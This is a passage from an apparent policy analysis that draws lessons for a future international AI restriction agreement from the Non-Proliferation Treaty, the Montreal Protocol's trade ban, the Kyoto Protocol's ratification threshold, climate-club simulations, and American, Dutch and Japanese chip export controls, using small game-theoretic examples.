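These figures help explain why non-nuclear members complain about the bargain. *A Broken Bargain*, from the security think tank BASIC, argues that governments increasingly treat non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful use as separate obligations, although the treaty was meant to link them. If so, a nuclear-armed state can ignore its promise to disarm and still demand that other states keep theirs.

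The failed conference did not change anyone's legal obligations, but a withdrawal would. A member may leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*, which relays reporting by Al Jazeera, says that Iranian lawmakers had registered ten withdrawal proposals, but the leadership had not publicly responded and the official policy against building weapons had not changed. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that lawmakers were still debating withdrawal in November 2026.

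Iran's departure could lead other members to leave too, since states that joined because others did may also leave if others do. Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would do the same as soon as possible. But when North Korea left, South Korea and Japan stayed, probably because they still had American protection.

### What carries over to AI

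Nuclear technology and frontier AI both depend on equipment that a few suppliers control and most states can't make, so a members-only import rule like Belfield's could be a strong incentive. Suppliers may be slow to adopt such a rule, since nuclear suppliers did so only 22 years after the treaty took effect. They may also later exempt a country they want as a partner, as nuclear suppliers did. AI suppliers would have less time to act, because better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a developer needs.

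The five-state exemption is a much worse fit for AI. The NPT is mainly meant to stop more states from getting the bomb, and it could do this without requiring the existing nuclear powers to give up anything immediately. An AI restriction agreement that exempted the leading developers would leave out the states whose restraint matters most. The United States and China would have to limit work they are already doing, which is closer to what the NPT requires of India than to what it required of most founding members. This difference is one reason given for modeling an AI agreement on a defensive alliance instead.

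An AI agreement's founders might be tempted to exempt existing frontier systems while banning new ones. The NPT used a cut-off date that had already passed. If an AI agreement set a future date, developers would have a reason to finish their largest training runs first. A past date would avoid that rush, but it would leave latecomers with a permanent grievance like India's unless the leaders also accepted limits on a fixed timetable.

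Argentina and Brazil may be the more useful precedent for the United States and China. Neither Argentina nor Brazil had to rely only on a global agency, because each could send its own inspectors into the other's sites. However, neither had an arsenal to give up, and no third country threatened them as China threatened India. An American or Chinese government that feared an unrestricted developer in a third country could be in a position like India's.

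## The Montreal Protocol and its trade ban on non-members

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Every member of the United Nations has joined it. Unlike the NPT, it exempts no group of states permanently, so the leading producers had to shrink their existing industries. The United States and China would have to do the same under an agreement to restrict AI.

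The best-known of these chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) describes how governments tightened the rules in stages. In 1987 they agreed to a 50% cut by 1998. In 1990 and 1992 they replaced this with a complete ban and added more chemicals. CFC production and consumption fell by more than 80% within a decade.

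### The rules on membership

The treaty could enter into force only after eleven ratifications. The ratifying parties also had to account for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986, according to a UN record reproduced by Qanoon, a legal database from Oman. So eleven small consumers could not bring it into force by themselves, and no large consumer had to restrict itself while most of the market stayed outside the treaty.

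Starting on 1 January 1990, members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members, under the text in UNEP's *Article 4*. The original treaty also discouraged exports to non-members. It calculated a member's consumption as production plus imports minus exports. From 1993, however, members could no longer subtract exports to non-members, according to the wording in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989). A member that produced 110 tonnes and sold 10 to a non-member would then have consumption of 110 tonnes instead of 100. In 1990, members agreed to ban exports to non-members from 1993.

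The treaty also restricted trade in goods containing the chemicals and included a threat to restrict trade in goods made with them. Members later judged the second restriction impractical and never imposed it, because customs officers cannot easily tell, for example, whether a factory cleaned a circuit board with CFCs.

Developing countries that consumed less than 300 grams of the chemicals per person a year could delay their cuts by ten years. Producers elsewhere could exceed the 50% limit by up to 15% of their 1986 output, partly to supply these countries, according to the treaty text published by the UK foreign ministry (FCDO, 1990). A developing country that joined could therefore keep buying CFCs legally for years.

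China and India still refused to join. They wanted industrial countries to pay all the extra costs of switching to other chemicals (Pfluger 2010, *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*). The founders had good reason to negotiate, because even under the treaty's rules, projected growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would have doubled CFC production from its 1986 level.

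In London in June 1990, members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund to pay for the transition in developing countries, and promised to transfer substitute technologies to them. They budgeted $160 million for the first three years, with up to $80 million more if additional countries joined. The fund was open to all developing members, so countries that had joined earlier also benefited from the concession China and India had won by waiting.

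Members can tighten existing limits through adjustments, without asking every state to ratify again. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* notes that the adjustments agreed in Copenhagen in 1992 bound all parties. An amendment that adds new chemicals, however, binds only the states that ratify it. The adjustment procedure would suit an AI agreement whose compute limit has to keep falling.

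### Who joined, and when

Mexico ratified first, on 31 March 1988, and the United States followed three weeks later. The European Community and seven of its members ratified together on 16 December 1988. When the treaty entered into force on 1 January 1989, it had 30 parties. The dates listed by InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental treaties, give these totals for later years:

| End of year | Parties |
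|---|---|
| 1988 | 30 |
| 1989 | 51 |
| 1990 | 64 |
| 1991 | 72 |
| 1992 | 96 |
| 1993 | 130 |
| 2000 | 174 |
| 2009 | 196 |
| 2019 | 198 |

(The totals include the European Community and leave out states that no longer exist, such as East Germany.)

China acceded on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992, one and two years after the agreement on the fund. Indonesia ratified a week after India. However, Brazil and more than twenty other developing countries had joined before the London meeting without waiting for a fund, though some of them may have expected one.

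Membership grew fastest in 1992 and 1993, when 58 states joined. The ban on exports to non-members, due to start in January 1993, may have hurried some of them. But the treaty's fund for developing countries had also begun work, and seven of the 58 were new states that emerged from Yugoslavia, Czechoslovakia or the Soviet Union. Timor-Leste made membership universal on 16 September 2009, 22 years after the treaty opened for signature. South Sudan and Palestine have joined since.

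Pfluger's account of China and India suggests that the fund and the trade ban worked together. A Chinese official had said that China would suffer most if the ozone layer failed, but would keep making ozone-depleting chemicals because it needed to modernise. China had twelve CFC factories by 1989, and its refrigerator makers exported much of their output. Membership gave these firms access to substitutes and kept their foreign markets open. China's environment agency also wanted to administer the fund's money.

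India was much less enthusiastic. Two-thirds of its users of the controlled chemicals were small or informal businesses that the government did not know how to find, and officials feared depending on substitutes that only foreign companies could make. They also thought the countries that had caused the problem should solve it. In Pfluger's view, India joined because membership was the best way to get assistance and avoid trade sanctions.

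Universal membership did not guarantee compliance. In 2019, researchers reported evidence that China was again producing a CFC it had promised to phase out.

### How the trade ban changes the gain from joining

*Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett 2009) attributes much of the Montreal Protocol's success to credible sanctions. One of these, the trade ban, gives states more reason to join as membership grows. A producer outside the treaty can sell only to other non-members, so each new member leaves it with fewer customers. A non-member that imports the chemicals likewise loses suppliers once members stop exporting to it.

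*Earth stewardship*, which draws on Barrett's work, describes the general effect as turning a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the others do, whereas in a coordination problem, a state wants to cooperate if enough others do.

The ten-state example can illustrate this with invented numbers. As before, restraint costs a state 3.5, and its own restraint brings it a benefit of 1, so it loses 2.5 by joining. Suppose also that it earns 0.5 from trade with each of the other nine states, that every member restrains itself, and that members and outsiders cannot trade with each other. If m other states are members, a state that joins earns 0.5m from trade, and one that stays out earns 0.5(9 − m). Its gain from joining is

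−2.5 + 0.5m − 0.5(9 − m) = m − 7.

| Other states already in | Trade income if it joins | Trade income if it stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.5 | −7 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3 | −4 |
| 6 | 3 | 1.5 | −1 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 0 | 2 |

The eighth state to join breaks even, and the last two gain. An agreement of all ten is therefore stable, whereas without the ban each would gain 2.5 by leaving. Once all ten have joined, no state loses anything from the ban, because there are no outsiders left to exclude.

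With few members, however, the ban harms members more than outsiders. The first state to join would cut itself off from all nine trading partners. A high enough entry-into-force threshold, eight states in the example, solves this problem. The Montreal Protocol's actual threshold was based on consumption, a fairly good measure of the members' share of the market. When the treaty took effect, its members made up at least two-thirds of that market.

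The example also suggests why the treaty needed a fund as well as a ban. Suppose restraint costs a developing country 6.5 instead of 3.5. Without the ban, it would need a payment of 5.5 to join. With the ban, and the other nine countries as members, it would need only 1. Trade bans can therefore make the necessary side payments much smaller, but they do not eliminate them.

The game-theoretic study *Who will win the ozone game* argues that developing countries had a strong bargaining position over these payments but didn't use it. It also considers the ten-year delay a source of instability. A country can enjoy the benefits of membership before its cuts begin and reconsider when they are due.

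### How much the ratification dates depended on one another

*Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner 2016) is the best-known test of whether states joining the Montreal Protocol led others to join. It models the treaty as a game in which governments decide in each period whether to take part. The net benefit of membership rises over time, and other states' membership can bring a government's decision forward or delay it. The paper uses the dates on which states ratified the protocol to estimate the direction and size of this effect.

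*The Participation Dilemma*, a survey by Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa (2022), reports Wagner's finding that states' ratifications strongly reinforced one another. This reinforcement shortened the time to ratification by an average of 12%, or 208 days, which implies that a typical state took a little over four years instead of almost five. Trade ties had the largest effect, an 11% reduction, and concerns about reputation and fairness also contributed.

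Seven months is a modest difference for a treaty that took 22 years to become universal. Wagner's model is better suited to measuring when states join than whether they would join at all, because it assumes that membership becomes more attractive with time anyway. States that trade heavily with each other might also ratify at similar times for shared reasons, such as new evidence about the ozone layer, and those reasons are hard to separate from the influence of one ratification on another.

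Reinforcement can occur without a trade ban. In a sample of more than 200 environmental treaties, Bellelli and colleagues found that a state's probability of ratifying rose by as much as 80% if all its neighbours had ratified. *Bandwagon Effects in International Environmental Agreements* (Werth, Russo and Sanches, 2024) extends the approach to global environmental treaties from 1980 to 2020 and allows states to leave as well as join. Its simulations indicate that measures to strengthen reinforcement can bring all countries into a treaty sooner.

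### Whether states would have joined anyway

The main rival explanation for why states joined is that restricting ozone-depleting chemicals cost them little. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) argues that American manufacturers had already begun moving to safe alternatives, so the agreement was largely in their interest. The US Senate approved the treaty unanimously. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that the expected benefits exceeded the costs for most countries, and that some influential states would have gained even by acting alone. If so, these states did not need a trade ban to make them join.

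Dugoua tested whether substitutes were ready before 1987. She counted American patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 promising substitute molecules and compared them with counts for other industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. The counts for the substitutes were low and flat until 1987, then rose by about 400% for patents and 500% for articles relative to the comparison group. A second method gave smaller increases of about 135% and 180%.

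Patents rose gradually after the signing, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. This suggests that companies had not been keeping finished inventions secret until the treaty created a market for them, since patents would then have jumped immediately. Some reductions were cheap from the start, for example through recycling or replacing aerosol sprays with pumps. But refrigeration and air conditioning needed new chemicals, and companies had to test whether these were safe and worked in existing equipment.

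This is good evidence against the claim that the problem was fully solved before the treaty. It does not show that the trade ban led states to join, because countries that joined in 1992 or 1993 could use substitutes developed after 1987. Dugoua argues that the modest first targets made companies innovate, which lowered costs and let governments agree on stricter targets later. Early members may therefore have made it cheaper for others to join, which would be a second way that membership led to more membership.

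Cheap substitutes better explain why a state would stop using CFCs than why it would join a treaty, because a state can switch to a new refrigerant without ratifying anything. If the switch cost nothing, a small country would have almost no reason either to join or to stay out, so the fund, the trade ban or concern for its reputation could easily be enough to make it join.

We can separate the two explanations by checking whether exposure to trade influenced ratification. If cheap substitutes explain ratification, there is no obvious reason why trade should matter more for Montreal than for other environmental treaties. According to Bellelli and colleagues, a study by Neumayer of six treaties and 175 countries found that imports and exports were relevant to ratification only for the three treaties that restrict trade, including the Montreal Protocol. Six treaties are a small sample and differ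 in many other ways, but the result supports the view that the ban had its own effect. It also fits Wagner's finding on trade ties and Pfluger's account of China and India.

The two explanations probably apply to different states. The United States and several other rich countries joined early because they had enough to gain from protecting the ozone layer, and their membership made the trade ban costly for states that stayed out. The ban and the fund seem to have mattered much more for China and India, whose governments put economic growth ahead of protecting the ozone layer.

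### What a chip ban would share with the ozone trade ban

Several draft AI treaties would deny chips to non-members. Like the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, a chip ban would lower an outsider's payoff, w, and would harm no one if every state joined. But while each new member of the Protocol took customers away from producers outside it, the effect of a chip ban would depend mainly on whether the few states that control the chip supply were members.

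Suppose an outsider loses 4 if nobody will sell it advanced chips. If all the supplier states are founders, it loses 4 whether the agreement has five members or fifty. The ban then works like a fixed benefit of membership, which can be enough to make even the first few states outside the supply chain want to join. If one large supplier stays out, other outsiders can buy from it and lose much less until it joins. Members that don't supply chips would still strengthen the ban by closing smuggling routes, since chips are small and valuable, and even CFCs had a thriving black market.

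A closer equivalent to the ozone import ban would be a ban on AI services from developers in non-member states. Each new member would shrink the market left to those developers. But members would have to determine whether a foreign company had trained its model above the compute limit. A similar problem defeated the plan to restrict goods made with CFCs.

Chips are so valuable that withholding them would put far more pressure on most states than the Protocol's trade ban did, but it would also give those states a stronger reason to make their own. China and India already had CFC factories, so neither depended entirely on foreign supplies. Most states could not build an advanced chip industry for many years, but a large state might eventually succeed.

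Members would also find a chip ban harder to maintain politically, because it would deprive their own exporters of customers and give those companies a reason to lobby for exemptions. The ban on CFC imports, by contrast, protected members' chemical companies from unregulated competitors.

Waiting for reluctant states to join the ozone treaty was acceptable because a few more years of CFC emissions did limited additional damage. China joined almost four years after the treaty opened for signature and could then delay its cuts for another ten. An AI restriction agreement could offer similar delays to countries far from the frontier, but not to a state that might build a dangerous system in the meantime.

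## The Kyoto Protocol and simulated climate clubs

Governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997 to limit the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. Unlike the ozone treaty, it had no trade ban, so a country that stayed out lost no markets. It did have an entry-into-force threshold, which let governments ratify without the risk of having to cut emissions alone.

### How Russia came to hold a veto

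The protocol could take effect only after 55 parties to the UN climate convention had ratified it. Those parties had to include industrialised countries that together produced at least 55% of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

The first condition was easy to meet. According to the dates in the UN Treaty Collection's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, Iceland became the 55th party in May 2002. Of the 54 earlier parties, only the Czech Republic and Romania had emissions limits, so the other 52 gave up almost nothing by joining.

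The second condition depended on a few large emitters. In 1997 the secretariat of the UNFCCC, as the climate convention is known, had listed each country's share. The United States had 36.1%, Russia 17.4%, Japan 8.5% and Germany 7.4%. At first no single country could block the treaty, because countries with up to 45% of the emissions could stay out. Then in 2001 the United States refused to ratify, which left room for only another 8.9% to do the same. Russia had almost twice that, while Japan fell just short of a veto. Everyone except the United States and Russia together had only 46.5%. (The European Union's fifteen members, which ratified as a group, had 24.2%, but they wanted the treaty.)

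The shares in the UNFCCC's *Status of ratification of the Convention and its Kyoto Protocol* (2005) show how the total grew:

| By | New ratifications that counted | Total share |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2001 | Czech Republic, Romania | 2.4% |
| Mid-June 2002 | European Union, Japan, Norway, Slovakia, Iceland | 35.8% |
| End of 2002 | Canada, Poland and five smaller emitters | 43.9% |
| End of 2003 | Switzerland | 44.2% |
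| 18 November 2004 | Russia | 61.6% |

Members could not make up for Russia's absence by recruiting another country. The list of shares covered only the 34 countries that had reported their emissions by December 1997. Ukraine was not on it, so its ratification in April 2004 added nothing to the total.

### What Russia obtained

Russia only had to keep its emissions at their 1990 level, while the European Union had to cut its own by 8%. Russian emissions had already fallen far below the 1990 level because the economy had shrunk, as fDi Intelligence's *Russia gets closer to Kyoto* noted, so the country could expect to sell its unused allowance. The US refusal gave Russia a veto, but it also made the treaty less valuable to Russia by removing what would probably have been the largest buyer.

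Russia received the first documented concession in November 2001, eight months after the US refusal. Countries could use some of the carbon absorbed by their managed forests to meet their emissions limits. Russia asked for a larger allowance than it had been given that summer, and the other parties agreed in UNFCCC's *Forest management activities under Article 3, paragraph 4, of the Kyoto Protocol* (2001) to almost double it, to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year.

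Russia then gave conflicting signals about whether it would ratify. In December 2003 a senior Kremlin aide announced that Russia could not ratify the protocol in its current form, but an economics ministry official soon contradicted him, according to Sawin's *Russia agonizes over the Kyoto Protocol*.

The larger and more disputed concessions concerned trade. Russia wanted to join the World Trade Organization (WTO) and needed the European Union's agreement to do so. In October 2003 the EU had set six conditions, all about Russia's energy market. Its major complaint was cheap domestic gas, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Putin Moves To Back Kyoto Protocol*. The two sides reached a deal on 21 May 2004. AFP's *EU offers backing for Russian WTO entry, gets Kyoto pledge* (2004) reported that the EU had dropped its demand that Russian energy prices rise to world levels. Russia agreed instead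 to double its domestic gas price in stages by 2010. It also got until 2007 to open its telecoms market and until 2013 to reform the fees it charged foreign airlines to fly over its territory, according to European Sources Online.

President Putin said the same day that the EU had "met us halfway" and that Russia would speed up ratification. Russia ratified on 18 November 2004, and the protocol entered into force 90 days later.

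It is not certain that this was an exchange. Putin denied that the two issues were linked, as Lawrence Journal-World's *EU backs Russia's WTO bid* reported, and EU officials said Russia had never raised Kyoto as a bargaining chip. The EU might have given way on gas anyway. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2004), published a month before the deal, argued that Russia was right to see low energy prices as a natural advantage. It accepted that the domestic gas price should cover all costs, and suggested annual increases of about 20% for five or six years as the natural compromise. That would have multiplied the price by between 2.5 and 3, so Russia got somewhat better terms than the commentary proposed.

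Henry and Sundstrom (2007), in *Russia and the Kyoto protocol*, conclude that Putin delayed partly to find out what Russia would gain or lose and partly to win concessions in other negotiations. In their view he also wanted Russia to look like a good member of the club of advanced countries. Bargaining was probably one motive among several. Russia did not get its reward, WTO membership, until 2012.

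### Choosing a threshold

A threshold for entry into force protects the states that join early and gives bargaining power to the last state they need. The European Union and Japan ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002 but were not bound by it until 2005. Under the same rule, their ratifications would have had no legal effect without Russia's.

A different percentage would have changed who could block the treaty:

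| Share of emissions required | Countries with a veto at the start | Countries with a veto after the US refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | none | none |
| 55% (actual) | none | Russia |
| 60% | none | Russia, Japan, Germany, Britain |
| 65% | United States | the treaty could not enter into force |

With a threshold of 40%, Poland's ratification in December 2002 would have been enough to bring the protocol into effect almost two years earlier. But its members would then have been bound while the two largest emitters on the list stayed out, which is what a threshold is meant to prevent.

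How much the last state can demand depends on whether the others could go ahead without it. In the ten-state example from earlier sections, suppose a treaty needs eight members and seven have ratified. If the eighth joins, each member receives 4.5. If it refuses and the treaty lapses, they all receive nothing, so the seven would pay the eighth up to 31.5 in total to join. If the seven could instead lower the threshold and proceed alone, they would receive 3.5 each, so they would pay the eighth at most 1 each, or 7 in total.

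The founders of an AI restriction agreement could base its entry-into-force threshold on shares of computing power instead of emissions. If two countries held most of the computing power, any threshold high enough to reassure either of them would give the other a veto. The founders cannot remove this bargaining power by adjusting the percentage, but they can settle the main concessions before the text is final, when several large states still need something from one another.

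### Why ratification dates are weak evidence of influence

As mentioned in the previous section, Bellelli and colleagues found that states are more likely to ratify an environmental treaty once their neighbours have, which suggests that ratification spreads. Wagner's results on the ozone treaty suggest that it also spreads between trading partners. The Kyoto dates show why such patterns are hard to interpret.

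The fifteen EU members all ratified on 31 May 2002. They had jointly decided to meet a common target, so their ratifications should not be counted as fifteen countries influencing one another, even though they were neighbours and close trading partners. Eleven countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America, including Brazil, India and China, ratified between 22 August and 4 September 2002. A UN summit on sustainable development was meeting in Johannesburg for most of those two weeks, and governments may have timed their ratifications so they could announce them there.

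Another thirteen states joined in the 90 days between Russia's ratification and the protocol's entry into force. Four of them, Qatar, Oman, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, joined within three weeks in January 2005, and Kuwait followed in March. The Gulf states had all just learned that the treaty would take effect, and as oil exporters they had similar interests in what its members decided. They may well have watched each other closely too.

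If a summit prompted twenty countries in one region to ratify, and none of them paid any attention to the others, the data would still show that nearly every country that ratified had neighbours that had also ratified. Researchers can allow for the events they know about and for measurable similarities such as income, but any common cause they miss will look like influence between countries. In Kyoto's case, one common cause was the rulebook that the parties completed at Marrakesh in November 2001, to which the United Nations attributes the ratifications that followed.

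Better evidence comes from a country that joins for a reason its neighbours don't share. Australia ratified in December 2007, days after a change of government. Tonga joined a month later and Timor-Leste after ten months, but neither had an emissions limit, and most of Australia's other neighbours were already members. The United States, the one large industrialised country still outside, did not ratify. A single case is not conclusive, but this one gives little support to the idea that one ratification leads to others.

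The clearest example of one state's decision affecting others under the Kyoto Protocol involved the threshold for entry into force. Russia's ratification met that threshold, which made the protocol binding on every other state that had ratified it, whether or not that state was Russia's neighbour.

### Climate clubs

A climate club is a group of countries that cut emissions and either reserve some benefit for members or penalise outsiders. The benefit or penalty is meant to provide the incentive that Kyoto lacked.

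The economist William Nordhaus published the best-known proposal for a climate club in 2015. Members would all charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on imports from countries that did not. The tariff would apply to all goods, regardless of the emissions from making them, because it is meant to make staying out expensive. Nordhaus modelled fifteen countries and regions, with tariffs from zero to 10% and carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne. Without a tariff, the only stable agreements achieved almost nothing, which matches the small coalitions of the standard models. Small tariffs were enough to sustain a large club with substantial emissions cuts.

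Suppose a country's exports to the rest of the world are worth 10% of its GDP, and its exporters have to absorb any tariff. If every other country is in the club, a 3% tariff costs it 0.3% of GDP, so it will join if meeting the carbon price costs less than that, say 0.2%. If club members buy only a third of its exports, the tariff costs it just 0.1% and it stays out. Each country that joins therefore gives the others more reason to join, as happened under the ozone trade ban.

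A more demanding club needs a larger penalty. If costs rise with the square of the carbon price, doubling the price raises the country's cost from 0.2% to 0.8% of GDP. Even if every other country had joined, the tariff would then have to exceed 8%.

Nordhaus's club works well once it is large, but it is unclear how it would grow to that size. Iverson (2024), in *Tiered Climate Clubs*, lists the problems a small club faces. Outsiders may retaliate with their own tariffs. Members have to make expensive cuts at home while cheap ones elsewhere go unused, and some of their industry may move abroad. Members also have no reason to consider the damage their emissions do to outsiders. In his model, an ordinary club of the United States and the European Union with no other members would raise global emission cuts from 7% of the ideal level to only 9%.

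Iverson's alternative is to ask less of outsiders. The founders set a high carbon price for themselves and threaten tariffs against any other country whose price is below a fixed fraction of theirs. With the United States and the European Union as founders and a fraction of 43%, emissions cuts would reach 32% of the ideal level. The founders cut more because each increase in their own price raises everyone else's too. This result depends on outsiders giving in rather than retaliating, and Iverson had to assume the point at which they would retaliate. His model also suggests that China would not gain from being a founder, although the United States and the European Union would.

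### A simulation of how a club grows

Nordhaus's model starts with the terms of a club and calculates which countries would accept them. A group of political scientists instead simulated how a club might grow from a few founders. They included 168 countries but counted the European Union as one actor, for a total of 141 actors. They gave each actor its real emissions, GDP and vulnerability to climate change. In the main version, climate change costs Burundi, the most vulnerable country, four times the share of GDP that it costs Switzerland, the least vulnerable.

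Every member must spend 1% of its GDP on cutting emissions. If all countries did so, they would avoid damage worth 3% of world GDP, and a club that covers half of the world's emissions avoids half of that damage. Members also trade with one another on better terms. This benefit, as a percentage of GDP, is a scaling factor multiplied by the natural logarithm of the other members' share of world GDP (in per cent), so it grows more and more slowly as the club expands.

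The founders are enthusiasts, who will start a club even at a loss. Everyone else is reluctant and joins only if its own gains cover the 1%. Let e be a country's share of world emissions, v its vulnerability relative to the average, and G its trade benefit as a percentage of GDP. A reluctant country joins if

G + 3·v·e ≥ 1.

The second term is the damage the country avoids through its own emissions cuts. For a country of average vulnerability with a quarter of the world's emissions, this term is 0.75, so the country needs a trade benefit of only 0.25% of GDP to join. China, the largest emitter, is closest to this position. For a country with 0.5% of emissions, the term is 0.015, so it needs a trade benefit of almost 1% of GDP.

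In each round, reluctant countries decide whether to join, and the rounds continue until no others want to, so a country that refuses at first can join once the club has grown. At the end, the founders leave if they are worse off than they would be with no club.

The simulation's designers tried three main sizes of trade benefit. In a club of just the United States and the European Union, these would raise each member's GDP by about 0.3%, 0.6% or 0.75%. The smallest is the most realistic, because economists had estimated gains of 0.2% to 0.5% from an actual transatlantic trade deal. The results for several founders were:

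| Founders | Joined with the small benefit | Joined with the medium benefit | Joined with the large benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | China | China, India, Indonesia | everyone |
| United States | China | China, India | everyone |
| Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa | nobody | nobody | everyone |
| The 30 most vulnerable countries | China | China | China |

China alone was a poor founder. With the small benefit its club collapsed, and even with the large one it never attracted everyone.

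The formula shows why universal membership requires the large benefit. Even if every other country had joined, a country's trade benefit would be at most 0.46% of GDP at the small setting and 0.92% at the medium one, neither of which covers the 1% cost for a country whose own emissions are negligible. At the large setting the maximum is 1.15%, so any country gains by joining once the other members have more than about 55% of world GDP, even if it doesn't care about the climate.

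The thirty vulnerable countries had the most to lose from climate change, but their economies were too small for them to reward other countries for joining. An AI agreement founded by worried countries with small markets and no chip industry would face the same problem.

### Conditional promises and open membership

In a second set of runs, members could promise a particular outsider that they would cut their emissions further if it joined. Unlike ordinary cuts, such a promise raises the outsider's payoff if it joins but not if it stays out.

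Such promises achieved little without any trade benefit. They brought China into a club founded jointly by the United States and the European Union, and into the club of the thirty vulnerable countries. When the United States or the European Union started a club alone, China joined, but the founder was still worse off than with no club and left.

When the promises were combined with the small trade benefit, India or the United States joined every club except China's. With the medium benefit, every club grew to cover around 80% of world emissions. The two incentives worked much better together because the trade benefit alone was almost enough for many countries to join, and a modest promise could then persuade them. The promises cost the founders between 0.1% and 1.2% of GDP.

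The designers assumed that members would always keep these promises and comply fully with the agreement, and they ignored the risk that industry would move to countries outside the club. The assumption about promises is optimistic, because once the newcomer is in, each member would rather leave the extra cuts to the others. When the designers added political costs for countries that had been in military disputes with one another, deals involving China suffered most, because it had been in disputes with both the United States and India. The same rivalry would affect promises to restrict AI, and an extra cut in training runs is also harder to see than a closed power station.

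In every run, any country that met the terms could join, so the simulation doesn't measure how much open membership contributes. But the larger clubs could not have formed without it, since they grew when early joiners made the club attractive to countries that had refused. The European Union, by contrast, has a large market to offer but would hardly admit a country for having a good climate policy.

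In the simulations, participation also rose or stayed the same when climate damage was 50% greater, whereas in the ten-state example a larger benefit from restraint shrinks the agreement. The simulated countries expect the club to continue without them, so greater damage makes their own cuts more worthwhile. If states expected the same of an AI restriction agreement, alarming news about AI might bring in more members.

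### The Paris Agreement

Governments eventually chose wide membership over strict obligations. Only 36 countries with binding limits completed Kyoto's first period, from 2008 to 2012, and they produced less than 20% of global emissions. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly every country submits a target, but each chooses its own and faces no penalty for missing it.

The Paris Agreement also had a double threshold, of 55 parties and 55% of emissions, but it counted global emissions. It entered into force in less than eleven months, while Kyoto took more than seven years. When joining places so little burden on a state, its threat to stay out is hard to believe.

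Wide membership can make up for weak targets if every tonne of carbon counts equally. If countries that produce 20% of emissions cut them by 10%, the world total falls by 2%, the same as if all countries cut theirs by 2%. Even so, the targets that governments announced under the Paris Agreement would have delivered only part of the cuts needed to meet its goal of keeping warming well below 2°C.

Letting governments choose their own compute limits would be riskier if AI is a weakest-link problem. A government could set its limit just above its developers' next training run and still count as a full member, and strict limits elsewhere would not make up for the loose one.

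## AI and chip arrangements that states have joined so far

No state has yet joined an agreement that limits its own frontier AI development, but many have joined weaker arrangements. Some states restrict exports of chips and chipmaking machines, and some have signed a treaty on AI and human rights or endorsed declarations at AI summits. The United States and China have begun a dialogue about AI risks.

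### American, Dutch and Japanese export controls

Chip export controls are the closest thing to a multi-state restriction on compute, although they limit another country's compute rather than that of the participating states. In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to sell China advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, tightened them a year later. It says the controls are meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips critical for military advantage.

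The United States could block most chip sales by itself, because American companies designed nearly all the AI chips that China wanted to import. It had less control over the machines used to make chips. The Dutch company ASML dominates lithography, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon, and Japanese companies make much of the other equipment. American officials therefore pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt similar rules. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. Japan's controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment took effect that July, and Dutch controls on ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines followed in September.

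The three governments wanted different things. The United States wanted to slow China's military use of AI without losing its companies' sales to foreign competitors. The Dutch government told its parliament that it wanted to keep Dutch technology out of foreign weapons, avoid risky dependencies and preserve the country's technological lead. But China was one of ASML's largest markets. Japan had similar commercial interests and reason to fear retaliation. Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese rules named China as the target. China responded that summer by requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips.

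American pressure had legal force because ASML's machines contain American parts. In October 2023 the United States cited those parts to claim authority over some sales of two older ASML models that the Dutch rules did not cover. The Netherlands began licensing those models itself in September 2024, so the decision passed from the US government to the Dutch government. In December 2024 an American rule extended US jurisdiction to more products made abroad (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). The rule exempted chipmaking machines exported from Japan, the Netherlands and some other partners, but not those from South Korea, Singapore or Taiwan.

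These rules lowered w, the payoff from staying outside. If a government refused to control its exports, the United States could control them anyway, while a government that cooperated kept the power to decide. American policy clearly changed Dutch and Japanese choices, through pressure as well as example. It is harder to tell whether the Dutch and Japanese decisions also depended on each other. Each government had reason to consider the other's choice, because ASML and Japan's Nikon make competing immersion machines, and neither government would have wanted its own company to lose customers to the other's.

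### How a second supplier changes the first one's ban

A second supplier's ban matters most when its products can replace the first supplier's. American and Japanese companies both sell machines for etching silicon, so if only one country bans their sale, the buyer can turn to the other. But only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, the most advanced kind, so the Netherlands could keep them from China by itself. It had done so since 2019, under American pressure.

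Suppose two suppliers make interchangeable machines and each earns 2 from selling to a third country. If one refuses to sell, the other takes over its sales and earns 4. If both refuse, the third country gets no machines. That outcome is worth 5 to the first supplier and 3 to the second, because the first worries more about its security.

| | First supplier receives | Second supplier receives |
|---|---|---|
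| Both sell | 2 | 2 |
| Only the first refuses | 0 | 4 |
| Only the second refuses | 4 | 0 |
| Both refuse | 5 | 3 |

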